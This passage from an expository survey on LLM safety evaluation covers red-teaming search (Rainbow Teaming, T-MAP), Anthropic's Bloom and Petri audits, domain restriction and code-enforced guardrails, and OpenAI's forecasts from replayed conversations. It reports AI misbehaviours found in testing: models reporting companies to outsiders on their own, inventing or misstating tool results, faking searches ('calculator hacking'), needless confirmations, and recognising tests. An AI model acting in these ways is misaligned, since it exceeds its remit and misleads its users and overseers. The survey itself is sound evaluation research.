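1. Choose an existing entry at random, and choose another cell as its destination. Cells with weak entries have a higher chance of selection.
2. Have a language model alter the entry to fit the destination's risk category and style. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Send the altered prompt to the model under test.
4. Place it in the destination cell, where a judge compares the answer it drew with the answer that the cell's current entry drew.
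5. Keep the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer.

An older version of the algorithm alters an entry and then determines its cell. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell first because a classifier could misplace entries, and because the model that alters them might otherwise produce few or no entries in some categories. Choosing the cell first is the same remedy as drawing occupations independently of countries.

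After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from two Llama models, and 98% did so from two models with weaker safeguards. The search filled the grid for every model, so coverage did not distinguish between them. The 92% is the share of cells in which a long search ended with a prompt that worked, so an ordinary user's chance of an unsafe answer could still be tiny. The prompts are more useful for repairing models than for estimating that chance. When Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model on them, it resisted later rounds of the same search better.

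They also tested whether the grid helped. The search did worse when it ignored earlier entries or when it altered entries only within their own cells. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies the method to agents, gives figures for a similar comparison. Its grid has eight kinds of harm and eight styles, and a test succeeds only if the agent carries out the harmful action with its tools, not if it merely agrees to. The table shows averages over five sets of tools, with 300 tests per set for each search.

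| Method | Share of 64 cells with a success | Different successful sequences of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| One test per cell, no search | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated, independent tests | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Refinement within each cell | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Reuse across cells, as in Rainbow Teaming | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 21.8 |

Reusing entries across cells succeeded in twice as many cells as refining them within a cell, even though the refinement method used an analysis of why each earlier test had failed. T-MAP does better still because it combines reuse with such an analysis and a record of which tool calls tend to work in sequence. These are probably the most favourable numbers available for using a grid to direct a search.

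The same paper concedes that coverage of the grid "is not a definitive measure of true diversity". An attacker could fill most of the cells by presenting one sequence of actions in many styles. *T-MAP* reports a success rate of 57.8%, or about 37 of the 64 cells, but those cells contain only about 22 different sequences of tool calls, so a developer might find 22 problems to fix rather than 37. *T-MAP* therefore reports diversity separately, by counting sequences and by measuring how similar the prompts are in wording and in meaning.

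Keeping more entries per cell doesn't remove this difficulty. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores many prompts in each cell instead of one, and collected 10,418 for one model, where the original method keeps 100. That gives a developer far more material to train on, but the number of problems found may not grow in proportion to the number of prompts.

### Many scenarios for one behaviour

Bloom, a tool from the AI developer Anthropic, dispenses with the grid. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, start from a description of a single behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. This description, together with settings and optional example conversations, forms the seed, the configuration from which Bloom builds a set of tests. It does so in four stages:

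1. **Understanding:** a model reads the description and examples and writes an account of what the tests should measure and why.
2. **Ideation:** a model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, each with a situation, a simulated user and the instructions that the tested model will receive.
3. **Rollout:** a model plays the user and simulates the results of any tools, adapting to what the tested model does.
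4. **Judgment:** a model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another summarises the whole set.

The headline figure is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

Bloom's diversity setting controls what fraction of the tests are separate scenarios rather than variants. With 50 tests and a setting of 0.2, the ideation model invents 10 scenarios and then makes 4 variants of each. More scenarios widen the search, and variants help show whether a small change alters the result, as it often does in scenarios with middling scores. The control works, since a second model rated the test sets as more diverse when the setting was higher. But Bloom has no named cells, so a user can't look up which kinds of scenario are missing.

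To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering users or defending inanimate objects. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its ordinary counterpart. Bloom separated the two for 9 of the 10 quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so Bloom was arguably right not to separate them. However, Bloom's seed contained the same description of each quirk that was used to instruct the altered model. The result therefore shows that Bloom can detect a trait that someone has already described, which is easier than finding one that nobody has.

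The choice of generating model considerably changes the tests, and it also changes the scores. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write 100 political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another case, a model was altered to grow steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. With the scenarios held fixed, most models that played the user produced a gap of about six points between the altered and the ordinary model, but GPT-5 produced a gap of one. A team that used only GPT-5 to play the user would have concluded that the quirk barely existed.

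Comparisons between models are somewhat more stable, though not completely. In a test of whether models favour themselves when acting as neutral judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four models in nearly every configuration. The order of the other three changed with how much the generating model reasoned. Gupta and colleagues ask users to report the seed along with any Bloom score, which at least lets others repeat the measurement.

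### Exploring from written seeds

Bloom tests for a behaviour that researchers have already named. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is meant for the earlier stage, when researchers don't yet know what they will find. A seed in Petri is a short written instruction, often a paragraph, that describes a situation to try. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation by inventing the user, the tools and the tested model's instructions, and it can rewind and try another approach if the first is unproductive. A judge then scores the transcript on many kinds of behaviour, and people read the most worrying transcripts. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

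The first release came with results for 14 models on 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and measures to make the conversations more realistic. The new seeds include scenarios involving collusion between agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Anthropic has since handed the tool to a non-profit, Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 scales for the judge. Users can also install its *Petri Bloom*, which generates seeds from a description of a behaviour, so the two approaches now share the same software. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

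Petri's absolute scores depend on how many seeds could provoke each behaviour, a mix Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary", so they don't measure how often a model misbehaves in real use. Suppose 10 of the 181 seeds could provoke deception, and a model deceives on all 10. Its deception rate is 10/181, or 5.5%. Ten more seeds of the same kind would raise the rate to 20/191, or 10.5%, with no change in the model. Comparing models on the same seeds avoids part of this problem.

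The mix of tests matters less in a search, because one transcript in which a model deceives its user is a finding whatever the average. In Petri's first release, several models working inside fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. The researchers then varied the situation one factor at a time. Models were more likely to report when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were complicit. Some tried to report even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A broad first pass found an area of interest and denser tests there showed which conditions mattered, which is what Petri's supporters want from a search.

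### The expectations behind the tests

Critics can object that these tools test only where somebody expects failures. A person writes the seed, or a model generates one for a scenario it rates as plausible, so failures that neither predicts go untested.

Anthropic's advice on writing seeds gives the objection some support. Ideas come from brainstorming, real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues. Researchers then try rough drafts on a few models and drop those that seem unlikely to be informative. Anthropic suggests including older models in some of these trials because they misbehave more readily. This saves effort but favours failures that existing models already have over those that only a more capable model would show. Anthropic had also described the whistleblowing behaviour before it released Petri, so that result wasn't a new discovery. Automating the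 process shifts the bias to the model that generates the tests. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions of the model that rewrites their program influence the search, and the political questions in the Bloom study show how far such assumptions can differ between models.

Supporters can answer that a search need not stay where it starts. An auditor adapts to what the tested model does, so a conversation can reach topics that were not in its seed. Quality-diversity search tries ideas from one cell in others where nobody had thought to use them. When Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom no examples in the study of self-favouring models, it arrived at a different but valid kind of scenario, though one less effective than theirs at bringing out the bias.

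Using several generators also protects against the quirks of any one model, but not against assumptions that all the models share. *Petri 2.0* ran every seed with two auditors from different companies, and Doan and colleagues divided their personas among three models.

The objection matters much less when a search finds failures than when it finds none. Twenty real failures are worth fixing even if the search for them was lopsided. If a search finds no failures in an area, the system may be safe there, or the grid's designers may have misjudged what would go wrong, and the grid looks the same in both cases.

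### Failures that the judge does not recognise

A search also depends on its judge more than a fixed set of tests does, because the judge's verdicts determine where the search goes next. Suppose a prompt leads a model to give subtly wrong medical advice in a polite, detailed answer, and the judge misses the error. Quality-diversity search will replace that prompt in its cell with one whose failure is easier to spot. Over many rounds, the grid fills with the kinds of failure that the judge can detect.

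The judge can also make the reverse error and mistake harmless answers for unsafe ones, and the search may then keep producing them. Samvelyan and colleagues tried to limit this by having the judge compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately, and by measuring final success with two other models. On 100 examples, people agreed with each other 83% of the time. The two models agreed with people nearly as often, 81% and 78% of the time, but still disagreed with them on about one answer in five.

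Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand for Bloom and compared their scores with those of various judge models. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. This statistic measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the transcripts. If the model scored every transcript two points too low, the correlation would still be 0.86, but many transcripts would drop below the threshold of 7 and Bloom would report fewer failures. Gupta and colleagues also compared the scores in bands and found the best agreement at the top and bottom of the scale, which is more reassuring. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, too few to show whether the judge is reliable for any one of them.

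Adding more model judges may help less than hoped. On 96 agent transcripts, the scores from *T-MAP*'s judge correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with those from three other models but at only 0.83 with human scores. Noise in the human scores could explain part of the gap. The models may also share blind spots, in which case a second model would often confirm the first one's mistakes.

Some failures are hard to see from a transcript. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether a complex proof is correct, whether code works or whether an agent finished its task, because the judge may not be capable enough to tell. Bloom also simulates its tools, so a test leaves no real results to inspect, such as a backup that an agent says it made.

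Missed failures are also harder to correct than false alarms. People using a tool like Petri mostly read the transcripts that the judge has flagged, so they can catch false alarms but rarely see missed failures. A team could check a random sample of the transcripts that the judge passed, but the sample would need to be large. If the team reads 100 of them and finds no failures, the true rate of missed failures could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or nearly 300 failures among 10,000 passed transcripts.

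## The case for restricting the system until its domain can be covered

Lists of risks and automated searches both leave the system open to any request, but some engineers would rather restrict what it does. If a chatbot answers questions only about one airline's baggage rules, its developers have a realistic chance of listing the conditions it will encounter, as engineers do for a shuttle bus that runs only in one district and in daylight.

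Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that evaluating a general model's safety is intractable without a defined operational design domain (ODD), because the model has so many possible applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf also argues that most audits of AI systems examine general properties and never define an ODD.

Khlaaf draws a comparison with type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard procedure exists for approving a "generic" vehicle in every domain. Evaluators can therefore assess each intended use of a model separately, without first testing it on every conceivable task. This also makes the severity of an error easier to judge, because the harm depends on where the model is used. Confusing milligrams with micrograms,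 for example, is much more dangerous in a hospital than in a quiz app.

### Building a hazard entry

Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories, which organisations can extend.

| Category | Main entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 17 | Human health, law, finance |
| Users and other people involved | 8 | End user, data subject, person who checks outputs |
| Vector (where the hazard enters) | 6 | Data, model, interface |
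| Protected characteristics | 19 | Age, disability, race |
| Assets | 7 | Data, computing power, money |

Assessors go through the entries and consider which hazards could arise when the entries interact. The main entries give 17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528 combinations. Fixing the application leaves 6,384, which is far too many to write up one by one, so the categories are more useful as a checklist than as a grid.

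The assessors record each hazard they find as a row in a table, with one field per category. Khlaaf's worked example is a program that classifies photographs of skin as cancerous or harmless.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of hazard | System design, in the training of the model |
| Hazard | The training data under-represents some groups |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
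| Application | Human health |
| User | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a cancer |
| Risk index | 2B |

The 2 stands for "critical", the second-highest of four severity levels, and the B for "probable", the second-highest of five frequency levels. The assessors then propose mitigations, estimate the index again and repeat this until no undesirable risk remains.

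A tester can learn from this entry to test photographs of darker skin. The B is harder to justify, since Khlaaf doesn't cover how to estimate likelihood and calls it an open problem, because the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. The entry also doesn't draw a boundary. Race and training data aren't conditions that a classifier can leave, the way a car can leave its permitted area. To restrict the classifier, its developers would have to add other kinds of limits, such as "adult patients, photographed with the clinic's own camera".

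### From one application to a test plan

Even a narrow application needs a good deal of testing. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) describes an agency that wants to buy small drones to search disaster sites. A language model in each drone turns text messages into commands. Testers can check whether it understands "make a left turn" and "after 50 ft", and whether it avoids physically impossible commands, such as flying through debris. Using a single model very broadly, by contrast, creates "an extremely large test universe", in the paper's words.

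US defence testers already have a method for testing narrow systems, the designed experiment. They systematically vary factors between a few set values, called levels, so they can trace a change in performance to its cause. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) applies this method to a system that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents, and suggests more than 40 factors, including the six below.

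| Part of the system | Factor | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| User | Knowledge of the subject | Novice, mid-career, advanced |
| User | Time available | Less than typical, typical, more than typical |
| Prompt | Error in reasoning | False assumption, mistaken facts |
| Prompt | Request for forbidden information | Unintentional, intentional |
| Document | Readability by machine | Digital original, good scan, poor scan, mixed |
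| Collection | Contains the topic | Yes, no |

If the two prompt factors each get a third level, "none", the six factors alone produce 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 648 cells. O'Brien concedes that even the simplest system of this type has too many factors to test in full, so evaluators must prioritize. Restricting a system to one application makes its factors easier to name, but the grid can still be huge.

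A fixed collection also makes some failures easier to recognise. Testers know which topics are missing from the documents, so they can ask about one of them and expect the answer "I don't know". Any confident answer is then a fabrication. With an unrestricted chatbot, nobody can be sure that a topic is missing from everything the model learned.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) applies similar ideas in its voluntary guidance for companies, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). IMDA advises a company to decide which of five common risks matter for its application, set a pass mark for each and then test. It sets no universal pass mark, because a medical application needs more accuracy than one that handles general enquiries. It suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These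 are modest numbers. If 50 random prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence).

Litmus, a government testing service that IMDA presents as a case study, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers. A chatbot could therefore give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. But a single failure of the most serious kind, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

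Under the starter kit, companies should also test the edges of the domain. A shop's chatbot should explain the refund policy for a television but decline to discuss whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes. The question about parents is easy to recognize as off-topic. IMDA recommends concentrating instead on requests that sound relevant but aren't allowed, such as asking a flight-booking application to reserve a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket.

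### Turning scope into an enforced boundary

A developer can tell a model to discuss only refunds, but the model may not follow the instruction. Agents can be restricted more firmly because they act through tools, and ordinary code can check each tool call before it runs. The starter kit leaves agents to future work, but Singapore has a separate framework for them. Under that framework, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), says that IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents when the framework came out.

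Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how much of an agent's policy code can enforce. They call such checks symbolic guardrails, in contrast to guardrails that rely on another language model's judgement. They considered six types:

- **Validation of tool calls:** before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to the customer.
- **Fixed formats:** reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user.
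- **Required order:** block all other tools until the customer has logged in.
- **Information flow:** keep other passengers' data away from the agent.
- **User confirmation:** have code, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation.
- **Response templates:** show a standard summary afterwards instead of one the model writes.

They then took the policies of three agents and sorted the requirements by whether any of these checks could enforce them.

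| Agent | Enforceable requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline reservations | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple checks, mostly validating tool calls. The other five require controlling the order of actions or the flow of information, which takes more engineering. The medical policy is the least realistic of the three because Hong and colleagues had language models write it. The two existing policies alone give 59 of 69, or 86%.

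These shares probably overstate how well the method would work on other policies. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found only five with verifiable rules that apply to everything the agent does. The airline and in-car policies come from those five, so they are clearer than most. Many other policies contain only a rule like "do not fulfil unsafe requests" without defining "unsafe", and code cannot check such a rule.

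The checks could hinder the agent. Hong and colleagues compared the same agents with and without them, keeping the full policy in the agent's instructions in both cases.

| Agent and model | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
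| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run broke the rules they covered, but the design guarantees this because the code rejects every call that violates a rule. The experimental finding is the change in success rates. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents but not for the airline agent, where GPT-5's improvement amounts to one extra task out of 50. It's safer to conclude that the checks did no visible harm than that they generally help. Where they do help, this may be because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining what was wrong and tries something else.

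Without the checks, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of cases on a set of medical tasks in which the simulated user tried to make it do so. Newer models probably break these rules less often, but a guarantee from code holds however good or bad the model is. The guarantee is still limited by the information the code receives. In the airline test, the agent supplied the user ID that the code compared with the ticket. If an agent takes that ID from the conversation, a customer who knows somebody else's ID can pass the check.

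### A refund agent with four tools

Suppose an online shop builds an agent to handle refunds and gives it four tools. The agent can look up an order, check whether the item has been returned, pay a refund, and pass the conversation to an employee. It has no web browser or command line.

The shop allows refunds within 21 days of delivery, once the item is back in the warehouse. An employee must approve any refund above $50. The refund tool enforces these rules in code and takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the conversation. Four factors determine what the tool should do.

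| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Owner of the order | The customer, someone else |
| Time since delivery | Up to 21 days, longer |
| Item | In the warehouse, in transit, not sent back |
| Amount requested | Up to $50, above $50, more than the customer has left to reclaim |

This makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells, as many as in the car example. The tool should pay immediately in one cell, wait for approval in another, and refuse in the other 34. The team can test all 36 without a language model by calling the tool directly, and can also test the values on either side of each limit, such as day 21 and day 22. Because the code follows the same rule throughout a cell, one test per cell is much stronger evidence here than it would be for a neural network.

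Even this grid can be incomplete. A customer who wants $120 back without an employee's approval could ask for $40 three times. Each request falls in the cell where the tool pays immediately, so the team could cover every cell and still miss the problem. The team could fix this by applying the $50 limit to the total refunded on an order, but only if someone thinks of repeated requests.

The customer's messages are much harder to list. A customer with two eligible orders might write "I want my money back for the blue one", and the agent might refund the wrong item. The refund would pass every check, because the customer was entitled to a refund for either order. The agent might also tell an eligible customer that the deadline has passed, and no check would run because it called no tool. Or it might promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer. Hong and colleagues point to Air Canada, which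 had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

The shop can close some of these gaps. Before paying, the code could show the customer the item and the amount and ask for confirmation, which should catch most mix-ups between orders. The team can also label messages by their properties, as O'Brien suggests. Four yes-or-no labels (contains a false claim, contains typing errors, makes several requests, asks for something forbidden) turn the 36 cells into a manageable 36 × 16 = 576. But "contains a false claim" covers everything from a wrong delivery date to an invented promise by the manager, so the team can test every cell and still have tried only a tiny share of the messages in each.

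So the shop can have strong evidence about when money leaves its account and much weaker evidence about what the agent tells customers. This is still a good trade-off for many businesses, because the enforced limits cap how much money a misunderstanding can cost, whatever the customer writes.

### When the same model is for sale to everyone

The company that developed the shop's model may also offer it to the public as a general assistant. Critics can object that tests of the refund agent then provide almost no evidence about how the model behaves in the ways most people use it. Khlaaf partly agrees, since a general model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. That is feasible for a shop with one use, but the developer of a general assistant would have to assess thousands of uses, or support only some and block the rest, even though people buy such a product largely because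 its uses are not fixed in advance.

Hong and colleagues found that none of the 55 benchmarks they reviewed for general-purpose agents included verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, compared with 5 of 25 for domain-specific agents. This suggests that general agents are far from having enforceable policies. Hong and colleagues consider them too risky for settings that need strong guarantees, even when trained to follow common-sense norms. This is advice about what to deploy more than a way to test a general agent.

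Following this advice means giving up some of a general agent's usefulness. Their experiment doesn't measure how much, because it compared only narrow agents, with and without checks. For example, the refund agent has no browser, so it can't track down a missing parcel on a courier's website.

Testing each application separately also doesn't remove the need to test the model itself. IMDA treats the developer's tests of the underlying model as evidence about how likely an application is to fail, and warns that further training can weaken the model's safeguards. If a model can help someone build a weapon, restricting the shop agents built on it won't prevent that while the model is available elsewhere without those limits.

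### When users leave the domain through a text box

A vehicle restricted to one district can use satellite positioning to tell when it is about to leave, but a text box has no equivalent way to detect that a request is outside the system's domain. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives the example of an assistant meant to answer questions about configuring clinical research software. A user may ask it to recommend a treatment, and even a medically correct answer could breach regulations. Zhou therefore treats advice outside the assistant's scope as a separate risk and would test whether the assistant refuses or redirects such questions.

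Deciding whether a question is out of scope often takes a language model, which can be wrong, so limits on topics are weaker than limits on tools. How much this matters depends on the source of the harm. If a customer persuades the refund agent to write a poem, no money moves. In Zhou's example, the answer itself causes the harm, so limits on tools do little to prevent it.

Developers can restrict the system further, but this makes it less useful to users. One rule in the airline policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably detect an explicit request. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code can enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A passenger who writes "you owe me for the hotel" would get no compensation. Replacing the text box with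 a menu would let developers list every input, but there would then be little reason to use a language model.

If the text box stays, everything outside the domain becomes one enormous cell. A team could ask the refund agent 200 off-topic questions and see it decline them all. This would rule out a failure rate above about 1.5% at 95% confidence, but only if the questions were a random sample of the off-topic questions customers ask. A team that wrote the questions itself has no good reason to assume they were.

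## The case for sampling real use instead

A team that writes its own test questions can't tell how often customers will ask anything like them. Some researchers would therefore draw a random sample of real conversations, look at how the system handles them, and use the failure rate in the sample to estimate the failure rate in use.

Testing a random sample of real use doesn't require a grid. To calculate residual risk with the formula R = Σ pᵢ × fᵢ × sᵢ, a tester has to know how common each cell of the grid is (pᵢ) and how often the system fails there (fᵢ). A random sample tends to include situations in proportion to how common they are, so its overall failure rate estimates Σ pᵢ × fᵢ directly. Somebody still has to judge how severe the failures are (sᵢ).

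OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view. It argues that representative sampling largely turns the problem of coverage into two others, drawing a large enough sample and noticing the failures in it.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer can't sample the real use of a model it hasn't released. Williams and colleagues get around this by reusing conversations that people had with an earlier model:

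1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
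5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Step 4 still uses a list much like a risk taxonomy, but only to classify what the model did. The list doesn't affect which inputs the team tries, so the team can extend it after drawing the sample.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and most of the other nine concern misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe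 only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with one of OpenAI's standard evaluations, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases covered by both methods, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

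Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model answered any extremism prompt unsafely, so the evaluation showed no change between releases, although the real rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This counts in favour of sampling, because a fixed set of prompts can't show differences between models once they all pass it. Without extremism, however, sampling is right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, which is too close to show much.

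The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Imprecise forecasts can produce a correlation this high because the real rates vary so widely, from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. If every forecast were wrong by a factor of two, some too high and some too low, the correlation would still be about 0.9.

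A harder test is to predict more accurately than a forecast of no change. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
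| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that false statements about tools would triple, which a no-change forecast can't do. But it beat the no-change forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues had preregistered this comparison as their main hypothesis, and the data do not support it.

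They point out that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 others. This helps explain the result, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much. The team also revised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release, when it had improved its software, though before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes.

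### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in real conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4. This would have removed errors caused by the age of the conversations, but the largest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the test environment and the real product. If the test environment had copied the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was test software that differed from ChatGPT's own, and says it has since fixed this.

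For agents, the environment is much harder to copy, because an agent's next step may depend on files, web pages and other services as they were at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services.

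They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about the rate expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have overlooked flaws that another model or a person would notice.

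### Tests that look like ordinary use

Replayed real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, mainly when users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

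They also measured how often the model mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning, and how often it discussed oversight more generally. On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. But in traditional alignment tests, the model reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

### What zero failures can rule out

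Even a perfectly representative sample may be too small. Suppose a team draws 1,000 independent samples and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%. For n samples,

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 samples, the bound is about 0.3%. That is reassuring for a small business, but ChatGPT and similar products handle billions of messages.

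| Independent samples without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1.3 million | 0.00023% | 2,300 |

To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, the team would need about three billion samples without a failure. The samples also have to be independent. A thousand messages from the same twenty people provide much less evidence about everyone else than messages from a thousand different people.

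The bound also assumes that the team would notice any failure in the sample, which is harder when nobody knows what the failure looks like. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated audit catches any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour must appear about 20 times on average to reach ten almost every time, so the detection threshold is roughly 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000.

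The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new behaviour above that threshold. The evidence that it would have detected one is weak because it comes from a single case. When the team ran the audit retrospectively on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found calculator hacking, which was new at the time and fairly common. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies.

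### Forecasting from near misses

Testers learn more from a sample without failures if they also measure how close each input came to causing one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that any one response to it shows a given behaviour.

Many inputs that look safe have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

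Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that a test set is too small to contain. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of this share is roughly a straight line for the highest scores:

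log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Among n inputs in real use, the highest score should be close to the one that a share 1/n of inputs exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ_max(n) ≈ −(log n + b) / a,

where a is negative, so the forecast rises with n.

Suppose a test of 1,000 inputs shows that one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of inputs grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, it falls to 2.7 for 10,000 inputs and 1.8 for 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 inputs is therefore about 1 in 60, although the highest probability in the test was only about 1 in 10,000.

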